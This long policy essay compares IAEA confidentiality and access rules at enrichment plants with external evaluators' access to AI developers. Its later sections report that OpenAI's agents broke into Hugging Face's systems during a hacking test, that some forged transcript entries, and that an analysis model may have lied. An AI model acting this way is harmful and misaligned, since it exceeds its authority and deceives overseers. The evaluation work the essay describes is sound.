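Iran and the IAEA disagree about when a state must describe a new plant. Governments with better records have disagreed with the agency about how much of a plant inspectors may see once inside. The best-known cases involve uranium enrichment plants, whose owners want to hide their machine designs from competitors but whose machines can also make bomb material. INFCIRC/153 gives owners some general protection and leaves the rest to the documents for each site.

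### The confidentiality rules

Paragraph 5, which keeps the attachments secret, also requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not share the information it obtains with other states or the public. It may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the work requires. Without this exception, the Director General could not report to the Board on Iran's plants.

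Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, IAEA staff must be prepared to study it on the state's premises. The state can then keep the documents, as long as inspectors can readily go back to them. Under a note to Code 3.1, the state marks confidential information when it provides it, and the IAEA may mark the documents it has examined on site. The IAEA's mark records that the examination took place and should make it harder for a plant to substitute a different drawing later.

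When drawings stay in the plant, IAEA analysts in Vienna cannot compare them with satellite images. If the state shuts inspectors out, the agency loses access to both the drawings and the plant.

The public learns very little about these plants. The list of facilities that the IAEA may publish under Code 5 can give an enrichment plant's nominal capacity, but for a fuel plant it can give only the size category, pilot or industrial. A competitor of the invented fuel plant could therefore learn its name, its location and that it is industrial, but not how much powder it turns into scrap, which would reveal a good deal about its costs.

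The special material balance area that a state may request around a sensitive process step can also protect a trade secret. Suppose the fuel plant has its own way of pressing pellets. Inspectors could measure the powder going into the pressing room and the pellets and scrap coming out without seeing the press. This works because pressing does not change the amount of uranium or its enrichment, so the measurements at the door should agree. An enrichment plant changes the uranium's enrichment, the property that matters most to inspectors, so measurements at the door are not enough there.

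### The secrets in a centrifuge hall

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges. Uranium hexafluoride gas enters a tall rotor that spins very fast. The heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, and small scoops draw off one stream with slightly more uranium-235 and another with slightly less. Each machine does little enrichment, so engineers connect many into a cascade. Larger pipes called headers carry the feed into each cascade and take away the enriched product and the depleted remainder, called tails.

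Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) write in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* that both the operator and the national authorities consider the design of a centrifuge's rotors, bearings, scoops and housings highly sensitive. The company fears that a competitor will copy its machine. The government also has to worry that another country will use the design to make weapons material. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed this danger when he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An inspectorate that leaked a rotor design could therefore contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, which its inspections are meant to prevent.

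Inspectors can do much of their work outside the cascade hall. They weigh cylinders, measure the enrichment of the uranium inside, and compare the results with the accounts. These checks can reveal that someone has taken declared uranium. They may not reveal that the operator has fed undeclared uranium through an extra valve and removed the product the same way. They also may not reveal that the operator has connected cascades in series, so that each one further enriches the product of the last until it reaches weapons level.

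A cylinder holding 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent contains 60 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity for high-enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so an operator who misused the cascades would need only one such cylinder to produce that much, even if half the uranium-235 were left in the tails.

In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from an American national laboratory, former IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls an early confrontation over access. After the safeguards agreement for the Euratom states took effect, inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, and the plant refused. Perricos says they could work outside, but from there they could not give assurance that the plant wasn't diverting material or enriching uranium to higher levels.

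### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Six countries that had or were developing centrifuges set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom to agree on how to inspect centrifuge plants. They were Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had by then delayed a model approach for more than a decade. The project produced the model approach in the early 1980s.

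The British, Dutch and West Germans ran a joint enrichment business, Urenco, under the Treaty of Almelo, and tried to negotiate as a bloc. Walker, using documents later released by the American, British and German governments, found that they could barely agree among themselves. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would conclude a facility attachment for Almelo on their own, against the other two governments' positions. An attachment covers only one plant, but the partners shared a technology, so Dutch concessions at Almelo could have exposed British and German secrets and would have given the IAEA a precedent to cite at the other plants.

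Walker sees a case that the partnership slowed safeguards at Almelo, but a stronger one that the three-country project, with the limited access it eventually accepted, did more for nonproliferation than a separate Dutch deal would have. The second claim is harder to support because the separate deal was never made, whereas the delay is on record.

Under the compromise, plants that declare an enrichment of 5 percent or less receive inspections outside the cascade hall and "limited frequency unannounced access" inside it. In 2009, Durst and colleagues put the usual number of visits to the hall at 4 to 14 a year. The IAEA typically asked to be in the hall within two hours of notifying the national authority. The plant also receives either monthly scheduled inspections or three to six short-notice random inspections a year, plus an annual check of the whole inventory, which can take ten inspectors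 five days.

Inside the hall, inspectors look for unreported equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, and for changes to the pipes that would connect cascades in series. They hold radiation detectors against the header pipes and take swipe samples. They can do all of this without seeing the rotors, which the centrifuge casings hide, because the pipes between the machines stay in view. To spot changes, they compare the hall with reference photographs, which usually stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the state.

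Owners wanted to limit the number of visits because each one gives outsiders another chance to see something valuable. The IAEA needed enough visits to make misuse risky. If inspectors make *n* visits a year, and each is equally likely to fall on any day of the year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one falls during misuse lasting *m* months is 1 − (1 − *m*/12)ⁿ.

| Visits a year | Misuse lasting one month | Misuse lasting three months |
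|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 68% |
| 8 | 50% | 90% |
| 14 | 70% | 98% |

Four visits a year would give poor odds of catching a quick operation. Even 14, slightly more than one a month, would miss three in ten, although the IAEA aims to detect misuse within a month. The true chance of detection may be higher, because workers must rearrange the pipes before the misuse and put them back afterwards, and an inspector could arrive during either job. Environmental samples, which inspectors have also taken in cascade halls since 1996, can reveal highly enriched particles after the pipes are back in place.

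Local terms can lower the odds of detection. According to Durst and colleagues, some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. A plant that admits inspectors only during a 40-hour working week is closed to them for the other 128 hours. Inspectors can also seldom sample the gas in the hall, though the IAEA's internal criteria provide for it. Operators or governments generally refuse cameras there.

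Instruments can reduce how much inspectors need to see. One monitor that the IAEA has installed on product pipes gives only a "go/no go" reading on whether high-enriched uranium is present. The operator does not have to reveal the exact enrichment or flow, but the IAEA still has to be confident that nobody has tampered with the detector.

The approach concentrated on high-enriched uranium and left a gap in detecting undeclared low-enriched uranium. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that critics fault the IAEA for not verifying how much work each centrifuge can do. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the surplus to make undeclared low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's design guide for enrichment plants acknowledges weaknesses in the original approach and warns that some plants could produce a significant quantity of high-enriched uranium faster than people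 once assumed. It describes later additions, including instruments that measure flow and enrichment inside the pipes, and random inspections combined with electronic mailboxes.

### Resende

Brazil tested the compromise in 2004, when a state company was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende using centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. Brazil wanted to hide a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one, which it considered a significant commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil worried two hours' notice might not give staff enough time to cover the sensitive parts.

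In April 2004 Brazil barred visiting inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components. The Arms Control Association reported that they could work near the plant and watch uranium arrive and leave, which was roughly the position Perricos described at Almelo. In October Brazil offered to let three IAEA experts see the pipes and valves, while panels hid the rest of the machines. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reports that the agency accepted these restrictions for the 19 October visit so that its experts could judge whether they would impede inspection.

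Pipes and valves were the right parts to insist on seeing, because they show whether someone has connected cascades in series or added an outlet. The panels made it harder to judge the capacity of the machines behind them. Inspectors who cannot see a centrifuge's size and shape have less evidence for checking the capacity an operator declares. The IAEA could partly make up for this by monitoring what entered and left the cascades.

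After a further visit to verify the design in mid-November, the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes him as confident that the IAEA could "do credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests. The reported terms allowed Brazil to cover the bearings in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but required it to redesign the casings in later modules. Squassoni and Fite add that the plan called for extra seals and cameras, or similar measures, where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. The new casings would hide the bearings themselves, so the later modules would not need separate covers.

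Both sides had reasons to compromise. Brazil wanted to begin enriching uranium by the end of 2004, and its government said the IAEA's acceptance met the safeguards conditions for starting. The IAEA had no additional protocol in Brazil to fall back on. According to a cable in Scoop's *Brazil and the IAEA*, a Brazilian official told American diplomats that the talks were routine and technical, and that Brazil already had safeguards arrangements for 35 other facilities.

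Others doubted that Brazil was only protecting its bearings. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil more likely wanted to hide where the centrifuges came from. It points to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, whom Brazil arrested in 1996 while Germany sought him for selling blueprints to Iraq. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Some critics also pointed out that Urenco had tried the two-bearing design and abandoned it as inefficient, which would make it an odd thing to guard. None of this proves that Brazil copied a foreign machine, and a less efficient design could still contain details its owner wanted to protect. Inspectors who agree to look only at pipes cannot tell whether a shroud covers an invention or a stolen design. Their task was to find out whether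 the plant was making undeclared material, for which the origin of a bearing matters little.

The plant has since grown to ten cascades, which have been operating since late 2022 and can supply 70 percent of the fuel that Brazil's Angra 1 reactor needs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Brazil signs contracts for expansion of its uranium enrichment plant*. ABACC, the joint Brazilian and Argentine inspectorate, has trained its own and IAEA inspectors at Resende in the procedures for such plants, which is some evidence that the two sides found a workable routine.

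### Managed access

The Hexapartite approach covers halls that inspectors visit regularly. Inspectors can also use complementary access under the additional protocol to enter research laboratories whose owners never negotiated what inspectors could see. States accepted this partly because the protocol lets them manage the access.

The state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build enrichment equipment. It may not use the restriction to stop the IAEA from doing what it must to provide credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. According to Durst and colleagues, the operator and the national authority need to explain in advance, in the state's site declaration, what access they will manage and why.

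Suppose inspectors at the invented fuel plant ask to see a laboratory where chemists are testing a new pellet additive. Staff could lock away the recipe, switch off the screens and cover one instrument. Inspectors could still walk through the room, use a radiation detector and wipe a bench for particles. They would learn whether anyone had enriched uranium there without learning what the additive was. If the cover hid a machine large enough to be a centrifuge, they would have to ask for another way to rule that out, such as looking under one edge or swiping the machine's surface.

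Staff can also hide so much that the IAEA cannot answer its question. The IAEA can then take the matter to the national authorities and the Board, but Durst and colleagues write that it typically makes a second visit first, after the two sides have clarified the limits. By then the site has had more than two hours to prepare, so the second visit may be less useful for finding items that can be moved.

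American rules let a private site deal with these problems beforehand. Under *Subsidiary arrangements* (15 CFR 784.5, 2008), the government will negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA on how managed access will work at a particular site, if the site requests one or the government thinks one necessary. The site may help prepare for the talks and may observe them "to the maximum extent practicable". The government and the IAEA decide the form and content case by case, in consultation with the site, which does not sign the arrangement.

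This gives operators a stronger position than they have with an ordinary facility attachment, which the NRC lets them comment on but not demand. Even after an arrangement exists, the rule lets the owner refuse consent when inspectors ask to come in, and the government would then normally need a warrant. An arrangement therefore improves the terms of a visit but does not guarantee one, and it is less useful to the IAEA than an attachment that has taken effect.

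How well the rule works in practice is hard to judge. Freeman, an NRC analyst, wrote in the undated slides *Experiences with Complementary Access* that the IAEA had until then chosen only NRC-regulated facilities for complementary access in the United States. The United States is also a recognized nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA has little need to look there for a secret bomb program. An owner's right to refuse would matter far more in a country where being refused entry to a laboratory might be the first sign of such a program.

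### Secret attachments

The attachments that record these compromises are also confidential. They show where the cameras and detectors are, which would help a thief, and a competitor could learn from the measurement points how the plant organizes its process. If operators expected the attachments to be published, they would have good reason to describe their plants as vaguely as the rules allowed. An AI developer asked to describe how it stores its model weights would have a similar reason for caution.

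The state negotiates the facility attachment with the IAEA and keeps a copy, so a government planning to divert nuclear material already knows where the cameras are. Publishing the attachment would mainly inform other governments, rival companies, criminals and the public. Secrecy therefore has to be justified by the risks of commercial harm, theft and the spread of enrichment technology.

These dangers are real, but secrecy means other states have to take the IAEA's word that the access is sufficient. At Resende they could read ElBaradei's statement that the inspections would be credible, and press reports of shrouds and casings, but not the terms of access. Outsiders learned of an earlier dispute only through a leak in the 1990s, when European legislators released a memorandum by Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, about his negotiations with Euratom. Squassoni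 and Fite say it described the agency's difficulties in trying to use new verification technology at Urenco's plants. Walker's account of the quarrel over Almelo appeared about 36 years after the event.

The Board can learn more than the public, but some of its members have enrichment industries that compete with the plant under discussion. An operator might object to those members seeing the details as much as to publication.

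Publishing the general method helps outsiders find weaknesses in it. The critics who noticed that inspectors do not verify the capacity of centrifuges could work from the published approach, without seeing any plant's facility attachment. But the general method does not show concessions made at particular plants, such as a ban on weekend visits or a panel in front of the machines.

Chemical plant inspections also combine public limits with terms set for each site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2015) describes an agreement between the American government and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on inspection procedures for one declared facility. The convention requires such agreements to follow models approved by its member states, which gives those states more say than the IAEA's Board has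 over attachments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* gives the limits for each category of plant. A plant in the convention's second category gets 48 hours' notice and at most two inspections a year, each lasting up to 96 hours. For the first category, which includes nerve agents, the facility agreement sets the length of an inspection. INFCIRC/153 also publishes notice periods and ceilings, so the two systems differ more in who approves the model than in what the public can read.

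A government could disclose whether inspectors may come at night, how many times they visited the cascade hall, and how often they left with a question unanswered, without revealing how its centrifuges are built. Paragraph 5 binds the IAEA, not the state, so it would not stop a government from publishing these facts about its own plants. A government confident in its inspections might gain from publishing them, but one that had bargained for tight restrictions would have reason not to.

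## What fixes AI evaluators' access today

Inspectors at an enrichment plant have a right of access that the government has already granted, and they argue with the operator over its details. Most evaluators of AI developers have no such right and see only what a company agrees to show them under a pledge or a private contract. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a model.

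The question of access now also extends beyond the finished model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often examined only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehavior, argues that this misses dangers that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and that it reveals little about the company's own monitoring. An evaluator who wants to check these things also needs logs and conversations with staff.

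### Tests before release and the White House accord

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release when developers allow it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern in the British government and the institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier evaluations but had no legal power to insist on this one.

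The United States also relies on consent. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) treats the order's framework as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The month is a definite period, but it is counted back from release, and a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it.

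On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The promise is voluntary, and its wording would cover an auditor who reads only a company's written safety policy as well as one who spends a year reading training logs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the accord's backers left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and who they would report to.

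### "Employee-like" access

In September, before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. These "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

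That standard is broad but hard to apply, because employees of one company have different permissions. An engineer may be able to read the logs of one training run and not another, and a company that fears theft will let few people copy its model weights. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Apollo proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to confirm or refute them. This would give the two sides a test for disputed requests similar to the one for strategic points, since an evaluator could ask for whatever it needs to check a claim.

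Anthropic is carrying out its promise in stages. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets about training. Evaluators would see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions, much as the IAEA does with confidential plant data.

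METR had already seen a good deal at both companies under narrower terms. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, with results published in March 2026. Two researchers, one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI, with results published in October.

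Anthropic has one older commitment with a more definite trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's scaling policy requires an independent review of a risk report when the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself deems the published report "significantly redacted".

Evaluators' right to publish has been harder to settle than their access. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. Within days Anthropic appeared to soften its position, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI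 said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent. INFCIRC/153 puts a similar restriction on the IAEA, but the Director General can still take a confidential finding to the Board. An evaluator under such a contract may have nobody outside the company to tell. The companies have also discussed having employees observe the embedded teams at work, much as states send escorts with IAEA inspectors.

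Evaluators' financial ties to developers also raise doubts about their independence. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

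### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published more specific terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with its own subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' announcements give further details.

| Assessor | Subject | Access or extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff; six people for four months |
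| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behavior | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow human intentions | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers, who report mainly to OpenAI's own staff |

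OpenAI's post also includes general protocols for embedded assessments. They cover the scope of the work, the secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Together with the separate terms for each assessor, they resemble a General Part and its facility attachments.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped". The agreed claims, models and evaluation periods set its limits, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Apollo can query mid-training checkpoints without OpenAI having to hand over the weights. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable.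 OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the system's logs, it can look for the gap and report it. Without the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, but it can tell the public that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

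The rule on conversations matters more because of a dispute in October. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the company had dismissed them over their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, CNBC reports. Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs are likely to volunteer less information to evaluators.

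Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, because an assessor who sees only selected checkpoints and approved staff does not have an employee's access. He also points out that OpenAI tied the pilots to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. He is right that the access is narrower, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers looks more like consulting than inspection. But the narrow terms make a breach easier to prove. If OpenAI refused METR the monitoring records for the agreed training run, METR could point to the term that promised them. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to treat someone like an employee.

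### What METR received in August 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is one of the most detailed public records of what an AI developer gave an outside team.

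The two sides agreed on the terms on 29 July, and the researchers started that evening. The terms listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the behavior, and set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. The team agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs, so the report cannot show whether OpenAI's security was adequate.

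OpenAI and METR had planned a visit of two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days.

| Visit | Main records | METR's view of their completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts, then about 200 more; 150,000 entries from the agents' shared message board, then all 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with more explanation of how OpenAI had chosen them | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
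| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | A little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |

Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its unedited written reasoning. METR used the message board to test whether OpenAI had supplied enough transcripts. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the matching transcripts for only three of those.

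Three out of 15 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25 percent of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20 to 30 percent. Allowing for matches its search had missed, the company estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity. It then assembled the larger set. Without the message board, METR would have found it much harder to notice that most of the relevant activity was missing. IAEA inspectors use the same technique when they compare one plant's shipments with another plant's receipts.

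METR asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing records, saying that reconstructing the rest would take substantial extra time. METR accepted this on condition that it could describe the gaps. After METR's second draft described them, OpenAI offered the larger set on 12 August.

The researchers could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyze the records. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit for its models tenfold over the three visits.

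METR lists several weaknesses in the records and in its own analysis:

- The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them.
- More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out better forgeries.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read. The team delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR caught it making errors and could not exclude that it had lied.

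OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's published report, except the general scope and terms of METR's work. OpenAI allowed it to include 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the published report notes otherwise.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It says this affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector whose right of entry did not depend on the company's goodwill would have less reason to let this concern affect a report.

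### The EU's power to demand access

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lets the Commission's AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

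Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), each decision to request access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and a time limit. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may range from querying the model through an ordinary programming interface to access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

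The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the connection and order the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust the model to answer them well. The operator of a nuclear plant, by contrast, can usually watch the inspectors.

A decision of this kind serves much of the same purpose as a facility attachment, but the Commission can issue it without the provider's consent. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. The IAEA cannot impose a comparable penalty on a state and has to take a refusal to its Board.

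The Commission, not the provider, selects the experts, usually after a public call. It must consider any contracts they have had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months, so Accenture's business with Anthropic would count against it. The rule could also be a problem for METR and Apollo, because the organizations with the most experience inside AI companies gained it under agreements with those companies. Such ties do not automatically exclude anyone.

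The power has a gap before a model's release, when embedded evaluators would be most useful. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model not intended for production. Article 92 may therefore not have covered that model, although it would clearly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

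The EU also has a code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not explain what that means. One developer could offer a few days with a public interface, another could provide a version of its model without safeguards along with the training records, and both could describe the access as appropriate.

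### Agreements without attachments, and attachments without agreements

The arrangements differ most in what happens when a developer says no.

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Access to what | Timing | What the public can read | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests | Developer | The model | Before release | Some results | The test does not happen |
| US order, June 2026 | Developer | Advanced models | A month before publication | The order | No penalty; the framework is voluntary |
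| White House accord | Each signatory | Left open | Left open | The accord | No penalty; the promise is voluntary |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Training, staff, development and deployment | Began by October 2026 for METR | Anthropic's description; METR's results | Depends on a private contract |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, code, data, logs and staff | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Summaries, with reports to follow | Apollo can publish the limits on its work |
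| METR's August review | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | Six days, starting the day the two sides agreed | A redacted report | METR could describe the gaps |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Anything from an interface to weights and hosting infrastructure | Time limit in each decision | The Act and its implementing rules | A fine, or interim measures in urgent cases |

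The AI Act is the closest equivalent to a safeguards agreement without a facility attachment. It creates a general right of access and consequences for refusal, but the Commission sets the exact list of what evaluators may see only when it makes a decision about a particular model. At that stage the Commission is in a stronger position than the IAEA because it does not have to negotiate the list. Unlike the IAEA, however, it has no standing schedule of routine visits that would let inspectors in without a new decision each time.

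The White House accord and the promises of employee-like access are as general as a safeguards agreement but do not bind the companies in the same way. The code of practice is more binding than these commitments but less binding than the Act, because companies can choose whether to sign it but must comply with the law behind it. The British and American testing schemes settle little beyond when testing takes place.

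OpenAI's pilots and the terms that METR accepted on 29 July resemble facility attachments without an underlying agreement. They name particular models, records, questions and periods, in places as specifically as an attachment lists strategic points. But an evaluator has no access if talks with a developer fail, whereas an IAEA inspector can fall back on ad hoc access when talks about an attachment stall.

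METR had some leverage in August because it could publish its doubts about the records, and OpenAI twice responded to those doubts by inviting the team back. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure at the time. A developer that cared less about its reputation, or had not just had a widely reported accident, could have chosen not to invite the team back after the first visit. OpenAI says it plans further embedded assessments after the pilots, but the accord doesn't set how much access they must include.

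## Who would sign an AI attachment and what it would cover

It is easy to define what a facility attachment covers, because a nuclear plant has fixed buildings, one operator and one government. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors last only weeks or months, but a lasting AI attachment needs to define what it covers in a way that still applies after the developer moves its work to another building or replaces the model.

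### Published proposals

No published proposal appears to call for site-by-site attachments as such, though several leave room for them.

The closest is a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) and monitors those above 10²². Each country would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that it declares to the coalition's technical body.

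Scher and colleagues leave many definitions and monitoring methods to annexes. They compare this to the NPT, whose parties settled the details of inspection separately with the IAEA. The annotated web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, acknowledges that the annexes are incomplete. Most of the annexes would apply to every country alike, as a model General Part does. But Article VII has the technical body vary its methods by cluster, using more automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access at sensitive sites. The body could hardly do that without a document for each site.

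Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. One counterpart is a confidential inventory of the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment at a data center, which the developer or the data center's operator would send to a central authority. It corresponds to the list of nuclear material that a plant reports after a physical inventory. The inventory would list what a site contains but would not set where inspectors may go. Krawec rates its feasibility low because no authority has the power to demand such reports.

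Choussat and Khoja (2026) suggest instead, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, that American and Chinese inspectors enter AI companies and data centers in each other's countries, with read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. An attachment would add little if inspectors could see nearly everything. Choussat and Khoja accept that trade secrets would leak, since they think governments can already steal them. A company or government that disagreed would want written limits on access.

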